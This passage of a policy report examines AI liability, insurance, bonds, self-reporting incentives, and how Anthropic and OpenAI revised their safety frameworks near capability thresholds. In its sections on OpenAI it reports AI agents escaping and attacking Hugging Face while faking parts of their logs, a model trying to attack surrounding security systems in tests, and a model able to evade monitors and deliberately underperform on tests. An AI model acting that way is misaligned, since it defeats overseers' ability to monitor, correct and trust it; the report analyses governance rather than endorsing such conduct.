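Prosecutors can still win a large total penalty when a court counts each violation separately. California sued Johnson & Johnson for hiding the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, and the trial judge imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each misleading leaflet, brochure and sales contact, or $344 million in total. The appeals court removed the penalties for sales visits, meals and health fairs because the state had not shown what the salespeople said. That left $302 million for about 242,000 violations.

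Johnson & Johnson had aimed its materials at surgeons and their patients, which made it easier to justify counting each one as a separate violation. An AI developer's blog post is more like the newspaper advertisement, because it addresses the general public. OpenAI could face a large penalty, but a developer deciding whether to release a model early can't know how a judge would count violations, and may well assume the count that gives the lowest penalty.

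### Harm too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability can give it too little reason to prevent harms larger than its assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $5 billion of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so lowering the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth only $500 million to it. The developer saves money by skipping the safeguard, even if a court would certainly hold it liable for all the harm.

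The largest AI developers are valuable enough to pay for harm that would bankrupt most companies, but much of that value would probably disappear if one of their models caused a disaster.

A fine for an irreversible harm is useful only if it deters the company beforehand, because no payment can restore what the victims lost. A larger fine adds no deterrence for an executive who expects a disaster to destroy the company anyway.

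In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that after a smaller accident, courts should make the developer pay extra for the disaster it had risked. If an incident did $1 million of damage but had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a $500 billion disaster, the extra payment would be $50 million. Companies would then pay before a disaster too large for them to cover. But a judge would have to estimate the one-in-10,000 chance with almost no data. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, which would usually limit them to $9 million in this example.

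### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability, which lets victims sue after a harm, with regulation, in which officials set safety requirements beforehand. He argued that the better choice depends on four conditions.

Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their risks and how to reduce them, because a company that must pay for harm will use that knowledge without anyone telling it how. Liability also costs less to run, since courts get involved only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful companies too.

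Regulation works better than lawsuits when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when it could escape being sued, for example because the harm took decades to appear or nobody could trace it to its source.

Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favors liability. But the worst harms could exceed what any company can pay, and some harms might be hard to trace, like the false police tip that nobody connected to Anthropic for two months. Both problems favor regulation. Shavell thought that many risks needed both approaches. For AI, that probably means leaving ordinary harms mostly to lawsuits and regulating the precautions against catastrophic ones. Regulators would then need to learn much of what the developers know, so disclosure duties matter even when they prevent no harm by themselves.

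### Remedies that take effect sooner

A court order can take away the gain from a breach before the company collects it. If a judge blocks an early release, the developer loses its head start, and nobody has to calculate what that was worth. This works only if someone learns of the plan in time and the consequences of defying the order are serious. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) lists a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation for intentionally violating an unfair competition order, with each day counted separately. Thirty days of defiance would cost up to $180,000. A developer with $500 million at stake could easily pay that, so the judge's power to jail people for contempt of court is the bigger threat.

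The advantage of making a company surrender its profits from a breach is that the penalty rises with the gain. But on its own, this penalty deters a breach only if punishment is certain. In the example, the developer has a 50 percent chance of keeping its $500 million and otherwise ends up where it started, so the breach is still worth $250 million on average. Adding a $500 million fine reduces that average to zero. A fine alone would have to be $1 billion to do the same. Lawyers would still have to argue about how much of the profit came from one month's head start.

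Licensing lets officials set conditions in advance and suspend the license of a company that breaks them. The United States does not require a license to develop frontier AI. Critics worry that licensing would protect large developers from smaller competitors, and officials might hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks depend on.

A bond is money that a company deposits before it starts work and loses if it breaks the rule. It removes the wait for payment and the risk that the company can't pay. Since 1977, federal law has required American coal companies to post bonds before mining. They get the money back after restoring the land. But the law lets states accept a large company's own promise instead of money. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, more than $2 billion of their cleanup guarantees were such promises.

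A $1 billion bond could make the early release in the example unprofitable, even though it would not cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Officials would need to hold the money where the developer could not access it. They would still have to detect the breach, because a bond does not raise the chance of punishment.

### Nuclear insurance before and after Three Mile Island

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when American utilities were only beginning to build nuclear power plants and insurers had no major accident to learn from. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The act required operators of large reactors to buy this insurance, added $500 million of government coverage, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

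In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with the industry's money. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. The owners would pay in yearly installments, so the last of the money could take about seven years to arrive.

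The first serious test came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Insurers had $140 million available by then, and within days their adjusters were giving families cash for living expenses. They asked people only to return what they did not spend, and some did. The insurers also paid more than 600 people for lost wages.

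Bigger claims took longer to resolve. In 1981, the insurers agreed to a $25 million settlement for economic losses and a public health fund. About 2,000 people claimed that radiation had made them ill, but the courts found too little evidence. The litigation did not end until 2003. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

Congress had therefore arranged the money 22 years before anyone needed it, and some victims received it within days, faster than under any other rule in this report. But the accident used only about half of the first layer of insurance, so nobody knows how well the shared fund would work. Compensating victims also does not necessarily prevent accidents. The owner's largest loss was the plant itself, which cost about $1 billion to clean up.

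Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because operators get protection against very large claims without paying for it. Its size depends on the chance of a terrible accident, which nobody knows well. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected an error in that calculation and got $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000.

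Defenders of the act reply that bankruptcy would limit what victims could collect anyway, and that the act at least guarantees them a large fund. This is a good reason to require the fund, but a weaker reason to cap liability when an operator could pay more. The cap could also prove far too low. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, roughly 12 times the American fund. Congress originally intended the act to last ten years, but in 2024 extended it to 2065.

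The shared fund gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes how owners pressed careless colleagues to improve because an accident at one plant could threaten the whole industry.

### Insurance and liability for AI today

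Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The leading developers would put their own money into a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, but American utilities mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by letting one another into their plants. AI developers compete directly and have valuable secrets to protect. A fund with only a few members would also spread the cost of a disaster much less widely.

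Ordinary insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) suggests four government measures to build a market for AI insurance. A law that required insurance nobody would sell would amount to a ban, so legislators might first have to create a public insurer or a government guarantee.

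Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to compensate others for some losses, with no upper limit.

Insurers find AI disasters hard to price because there is no record of past ones. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) says the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for severe AI risks. The AI estimates would be rough, without the historical record that exists for terrorism, but they would still help officials decide how large a bond or an insurance requirement should be.

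Governments have made uneven progress on liability. SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it passed, according to Winshell. The Trump administration has since embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026) foresees conflicts over who will pay, in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. In Europe, the Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to help victims of AI prove their claims, but withdrew it in 2025. A broader EU directive on defective products now covers software, so people injured by a faulty AI system will not have to prove negligence. This directive applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

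No American or EU law in force appears to require frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe or post a bond.

### Do heavy penalties discourage disclosure?

A developer that expects a huge fine has a strong reason to hide a breach. Suppose the fine is $1 billion and there is a 50 percent chance that someone else will discover the breach. Reporting it costs $1 billion, while staying silent costs $500 million on average, and the difference grows with the fine.

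Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting* (1994) that the state can charge companies that report their own breaches slightly less than the average cost of staying silent, which in this case is $500 million. Reporting then becomes cheaper than staying silent, but a developer that reports still pays almost $500 million, so the discount hardly weakens deterrence.

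American regulators have used discounts like this for decades. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the fine for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. It can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so companies can't keep the profit by reporting themselves. In 1993, the Justice Department promised that the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess would escape prosecution if it met certain conditions. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month.

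The cartel figures probably overstate what such a discount would do for AI, because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. A developer acting alone doesn't face that pressure, though its employees might disclose the breach or its victims might notice the attack, as Hugging Face did.

A discount for self-reporting also won't reveal breaches that the company never looks for. A developer that keeps no logs has little to report, and heavy fines give it more reason not to keep them. To counter this, legislators can make the penalty for missing records as large as the penalty for the breach. The EU has done something close to this, setting the same maximum fine for withholding documents or refusing access to a model as for breaking the safety rules. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million, which gives a developer little reason to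 report if it expects a billion-dollar lawsuit over the incident.

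## Holding companies to their own safety frameworks as thresholds are reached

SB 53 allows California to penalize a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and can change it. Until 2025, no leading developer had announced that a model might have reached a dangerous capability, so nobody knew how companies would treat these promises when one arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since made such announcements.

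### The early pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, and nine more joined over the next year. The promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognize AI-generated content. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned each promise into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that the companies had met them. The 16 companies averaged just over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

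A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security could still score zero. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a company's defenses would help thieves. But the pledges included no private way to check security either, so outsiders could not tell whether a company with a zero had excellent security or none.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asks outside experts to grade developers' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep much more capable systems under control. These grades reflect what the experts think companies should do, which is often more than the companies promised.

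At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered 12 published frameworks, all from signatories, and Williams and Freund also counted 12 in February 2026. A year after the deadline, 8 of the 20 companies had apparently not published a framework that either count included.

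Meeting the publication deadline also required little. xAI met it with a draft that applied only to future models, then took about six months to publish the final version it had promised within three. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

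The most demanding part of the Seoul pledge is a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep the risks below thresholds it sets itself. What Anthropic and OpenAI did near their thresholds gives some idea of whether a company would keep this promise, which counting published frameworks cannot show.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally described its policy as a requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

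The first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, as its policy required. It later judged the cost reasonable. But eight days before switching them on, it had narrowed the security standard they had to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to misuse a released model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. That is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to know whether the company would have reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

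The protections also had a large gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run for 11 months on the platforms where about 50,000 people, mostly hired through outside vendors, tested and rated the company's models. The setting that turned off the filters also kept these conversations from reaching any reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

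Anthropic's policy allowed weaker filters for trusted users only if access controls and monitoring took their place, and the company seems to have broken this rule, probably by accident. The apparent violation went undetected for most of a year, even though Anthropic was trying to comply. The public learned of it from one of the company's regular Risk Reports. Anthropic introduced these reports in 2026, in the same policy revision that removed its promise to pause.

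Anthropic made that revision as its models neared another threshold. On February 10, 2026, it said that its latest model had not reached the threshold at which AI could do much of the company's own research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include the stronger protections for more dangerous models, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One reason it gave is that less careful rivals could take the lead. Another is that the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, a report by the research organization RAND describes security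 against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it grades itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a very capable model and leaves out important information. Before that requirement applied, Anthropic gave METR nonpublic material so it could review part of the first report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The earlier policy might not have produced this useful finding, but a bad review does not require Anthropic to stop anything.

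### Thresholds that moved again

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Two of the changes affected what counts as a dangerous capability.

In February, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team make one. In May, the company changed it to models that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need. According to The Next Web, the company's August report acknowledged that its models might significantly help such a team, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. The models would therefore quite possibly have met the old one.

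The May version also covers weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, while the February version required a far worse one. Crossing the threshold would have changed less than one might expect, because Anthropic's plan at that level is mainly to extend its existing protections to more uses.

The threshold for automated research matters more, because the policy's remaining promises to delay depend on it. Under version 3.4 of the policy (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the overall pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic added that the second condition is not met if progress is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI researchers doubled it back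 to normal, AI would be responsible for half of all progress but the model would still be below the threshold.

Anthropic's reason for this is that the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. The company also admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each change is defensible on its own, but the company closest to a threshold has repeatedly redefined that threshold, so outsiders have no fixed version to hold the company to.

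### OpenAI and the first "critical" model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development and before release.

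OpenAI reached this point with Astra, a model that was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Announced that it was rewriting the framework, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
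| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's August 7 announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), limits the pause to activities that fell short of the new controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after the break-in, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter rules. OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra, although the framework contains the word "halt".

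Whether this broke the framework depends on when the duty began. If it began on August 7, OpenAI should arguably have stopped all development until it had specified its Critical safeguards. If it began with the formal rating on September 1, the safeguards were already in place, so no halt was required. OpenAI decides when to make the rating, so it can avoid a halt by finishing the safeguards first. A sensible company would do roughly the same, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI is being cautious or avoiding a halt.

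OpenAI did make sacrifices. It delayed a major training run and limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also requires new monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring uses about 20 percent more computation.

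The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is mixed. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though other filters might have caught it. OpenAI also built tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

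OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to, and that it can deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes safeguards for the High level in some detail but sets no standard for the Critical level. When OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough, no one else could check that judgment against an earlier standard.

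OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite only after Astra might have reached that level, and released Astra before announcing a finished version of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates to 2023. The Next Web adds that outside organizations will be involved in the rewrite, and that OpenAI in July dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

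The break-in itself may have involved a more basic failure to apply required safeguards. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattacks, and at that level its framework requires safeguards against a model acting on its own during large-scale internal use. OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model. The framework's list of possible safeguards includes recording agents' actions in "an uneditable database", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs. OpenAI could reply that the list is illustrative and that a test is not a large-scale deployment, although about 1,200 agents found the message board.

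### The clauses side by side

| Subject | Earlier clause | Later clause | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: when to stop | 2025: "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | February 2026: "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in certain competitive situations | The duty now depends on rivals |
| Anthropic: new weapons | February 2026: "significantly help threat actors" | May 2026: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A model must help more to meet the threshold, but the disaster can be smaller |
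| OpenAI: when to release | 2023: no release above "medium" risk | 2025: release allowed once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A judgment replaced a fixed level |
| OpenAI: when to stop | 2023: no further development if the risk was still critical after safeguards | 2025: "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards | The company's own standard decides when work can resume |

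The change in OpenAI's release rule is smaller than it looks, because both the 2023 and 2025 frameworks allow the release of a very capable model if its safeguards are good enough. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, but under the 2023 framework that risk was measured after safeguards. The 2025 version states this more explicitly and describes the safeguards in more detail. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in the 2025 version and left it to its product usage rules.

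### When a competitor moves first

Both companies have clauses that let a rival's behavior weaken their obligations. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its September announcements about Astra.

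The reasoning is that a safeguard does little good if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This holds for one company alone but fails when many companies rely on it. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster, and each of ten other developers would add half a percentage point by weakening its safeguards. Each could truthfully say that its own contribution was small, but together they would double the risk. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits how much it can weaken its safeguards, but still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

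Anthropic's clauses instead list the situations in which it will delay. If it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. If at least one close competitor can't make that argument, Anthropic has no duty to delay. This is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which people would most want someone to slow down.

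If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, so the decision isn't left entirely to the chief executive. The trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. Anthropic must also explain publicly how the comparison with competitors affected its decision. These requirements may discourage weak excuses, but they don't prevent the company from continuing.

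### Did the promises ever bind?

The companies have a good case for revising rules written in 2023. Most AI models then could only chat, and nobody had much experience measuring their dangers. One of Anthropic's original thresholds concerned a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. By 2024 the company had concluded that this ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify the protections it triggered. Keeping to a bad guess would have used money and staff that could have gone to more serious risks.

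The argument about unilateral restraint is also partly right. If one of five leading developers pauses, the others can still develop the dangerous capability, and the company that cared most about safety has less influence when they do. This explains why a company might decline to promise a pause. It is a weaker reason to withdraw an existing promise, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. When it rewrote the policy, it also admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast, before the promise had required it to pause.

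Anthropic voluntarily paused releases in November 2026, which suggests that it thought restraint by one developer could achieve something, despite its earlier argument. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this did not create an enforceable duty to do so.

Critics think the revisions show how little such promises are worth. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous, even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI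 have so far made good decisions about what to release.

If Mowshowitz is right, a safety framework is a useful guide to what a company worries about, but it doesn't reliably predict what the company will do when a rule becomes burdensome.

The frameworks have still been of some use. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons, and OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before releasing it. Like the treaties on blinding lasers and ozone, the frameworks have worked best when they required little sacrifice, as in these two cases. No AI company has yet publicly kept a threshold rule that it thought was mistaken and that would have made it fall behind its competitors.

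### Telling learning from retreat

A company that changes its safety framework will describe the change as an improvement, whether it has learned something or is backing out of a commitment. Three questions help distinguish the two cases: whether the company gave notice before the change took effect, whether it published evidence that the old rule was wrong, and whether the new rule protects people from the same danger at least as well.

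| Revision | Advance notice | Published reasons or evidence | Protection compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | None | Admitted finishing one round three days late, and argued that the deadline led to rushed tests | Less frequent, possibly better tests |
| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders excluded from the security standard | None | An argument about likely threats | Weaker against theft |
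| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause removed | None | Detailed reasons | Weaker limits, much more disclosure |
| Anthropic, May 2026: weapons threshold reworded | None | A one-line reason in the change log | Mixed |
| OpenAI, April 2025: new framework | None | A list of changes with reasons | More detailed safeguards, fewer risks tracked and a competitor clause |
| OpenAI, rewrite announced August 2026 | Yes | Some, about Astra and the break-in | Unknown until the text is finished |

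"None" here means that the company published the new text on the day it took effect. Employees and outside advisers may have seen drafts.

The change to Anthropic's testing schedule looks most like a company learning from experience. Anthropic admitted a small breach, explained the cause and chose a schedule it could keep. Skeptics could still point out that the new rule allows what had been a breach under the old one, but a gap of a few months between tests mattered less in 2024 than it would now.

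The February 2026 revision is much harder to classify. Anthropic explained its reasoning at length and added disclosures that have already exposed serious mistakes, including its own. But better information about a danger does not replace a promise to stop creating it. The revision does not offer equal protection, and Anthropic more or less concedes this by calling the stronger measures recommendations.

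A company knows most about a threshold when a model is close to it, so honest corrections are most likely then, but the company also has the strongest reason to want a weaker rule. The fairest response is to demand more evidence for a change made near the threshold than for one made years ahead. Mowshowitz similarly argues that companies should sometimes make real sacrifices to follow a rule they have come to think is silly. He adds that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because otherwise nobody would write a strict one.

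### Making a promise harder to rewrite

A notice period would stop a company from changing a rule in order to release a particular model. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. If OpenAI had been required to give 90 days' notice before weakening its framework, a change announced on August 7 would have taken effect on November 5, and the old text would have applied to the release. Companies should be able to tighten a rule immediately. They would need an exception for a rule that turned out to be dangerous, such as one that delayed an urgent security fix.

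Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a set notice period before changes to its framework take effect. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document" and promises no notice. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes the framework required by the law must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change after it has happened. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to send updated frameworks to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office also receives the update after the decision, but it has the power to ask questions.

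Another option is to require someone else's consent to changes in the framework. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends changes and the company's leadership decides. Leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group, although the board can reverse leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object, but the policy does not let it block a change.

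Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and has required the trust's approval of the reviewers. The trust did not request a review of the August report, even though Anthropic used that report to disclose the gap in the weapons filters and raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The trustees may have had good reasons, such as wanting to give a new process time to settle. But if the trust never uses its powers, outsiders will have little evidence that it would use them when it mattered.

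Giving the trust a veto over any weakening of the thresholds would be a simple improvement, but it would work only if the trustees had enough technical help to disagree with the company's researchers and the company could not easily remove the veto. An outside party with its own legal rights would be harder for the company to bypass. California's attorney general already has an agreement with OpenAI that OpenAI cannot amend alone, and a similar agreement could require the state's consent before OpenAI weakened a threshold.

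A statute can also turn a company's promise into a duty. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says of SB 53 that "once you’ve set the rules, you have to follow through with it". He was discussing his group's accusation that OpenAI had not followed its own rules.

The law may not enforce the companies' best-known promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements, and Anthropic also handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance document. But OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A court might treat OpenAI's two documents as connected, because OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the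 foundation of its approach. A company could argue that only the document it wrote to comply with the law is binding.

Having two documents lets a company be ambitious in one and careful in the other. This is useful because a company that faced a fine for missing any published goal would publish only easy goals. But a customer or legislator who reads the ambitious document may think it is legally binding. SB 53 could require each developer to label every safety commitment as binding or aspirational, and could treat unlabeled ones as binding.

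The law could also require a developer to register a model's thresholds and required safeguards before starting a large training run, and bar it from weakening them for that model without outside approval. The developer could still write different rules for its next model, but it would have to do so before knowing which threshold that model would reach.

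## Keeping governments to a rule when applying it becomes costly

A law could stop a developer from weakening a threshold just before its model reaches it, but governments can also back down by declining to apply their own rule, postponing it or repealing it. They are most tempted to do this when applying the rule would mean closing a bank, abandoning a dam or switching off an AI model that millions of people use.

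### Why companies discount a sincere threat

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that time inconsistency can lead even a well-informed government with good intentions to a bad outcome. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If people believed that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that it will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and taxpayers pay for the levees.

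The two economists concluded that even policymakers who are not "stupid or evil" should follow rules, because an official who makes the best decision at each moment overlooks how people's expectation of that decision has already affected what they do.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a government warns that it will shut down for six months any developer that trains a very capable model without a certain safeguard. The safeguard costs the developer $1 billion and spares the public $5 billion of expected harm. A shutdown would prevent the same harm but cost the developer $10 billion and do $8 billion of damage to hospitals, businesses and others that rely on its models.

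| What happens | Result for the developer | Result for the public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer installs the safeguard | Loses $1 billion | Gains $5 billion |
| The developer skips it, and the government shuts it down | Loses $10 billion | Loses $3 billion |
| The developer skips it, and the government does nothing | No change | No change |

If the developer believes the government's threat of a shutdown, the public gains $5 billion and the shutdown never happens. But once the developer has skipped the safeguard, a shutdown would leave the public $3 billion worse off than doing nothing. A developer that works this out will expect the government not to carry out the threat, so it will skip the safeguard and keep its $1 billion.

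The government's threat doesn't need to be completely believable. The safeguard costs the developer $1 billion and a shutdown would cost it $10 billion, so it will install the safeguard if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 10 percent. Threatening a longer shutdown might not help, because it would also hurt the public more, and the developer would therefore think the government even less likely to carry it out.

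A government might still carry out the threat to convince other developers that it will enforce the rule. If just one of them later installed the safeguard as a result, the public would gain more than it had lost from the shutdown. But the minister who takes the blame for the shutdown may have left office before that happens.

Economists have found the same problem in many areas of policy. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* applies the idea to inflation, taxes and bank regulation.

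### Europe's deficit limit, 2003

In 1995 Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed that euro countries with deficits above 3 percent of their economic output should pay a penalty automatically, without a political vote. The agreement governments reached in 1997 kept the limit, but finance ministers had to vote on each step toward a penalty.

In 2003 Germany and France both exceeded the limit for a second year, with deficits of about 4 percent. The European Commission recommended giving them formal notice to cut their deficits, the last stage before penalties. On November 25, the ministers declined. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. Among the countries using the euro, only Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain supported the Commission. The ministers put the cases on hold and accepted promises from both governments to get below the limit by 2005.

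They had respectable reasons. Germany's economy had stopped growing, and large spending cuts or tax increases could have deepened the slump. The German government was also pushing through unpopular labor reforms that it expected to improve public finances later. The Commission's own president, Romano Prodi, had called the budget rules "stupid" a year earlier because they were so rigid.

In July 2004, the EU's highest court annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the deficit procedure against France and Germany, but it could not make ministers vote for the Commission's recommendations. Governments loosened the rules in 2005. Both countries' deficits were below the 3 percent limit by 2006, so the leniency probably did little direct damage to their finances, but it damaged the rule's credibility. Portugal had raised its sales tax in 2002 to get back under the limit, and its voters could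 now see that larger countries did not have to make the same effort.

### Credit Suisse, 2023

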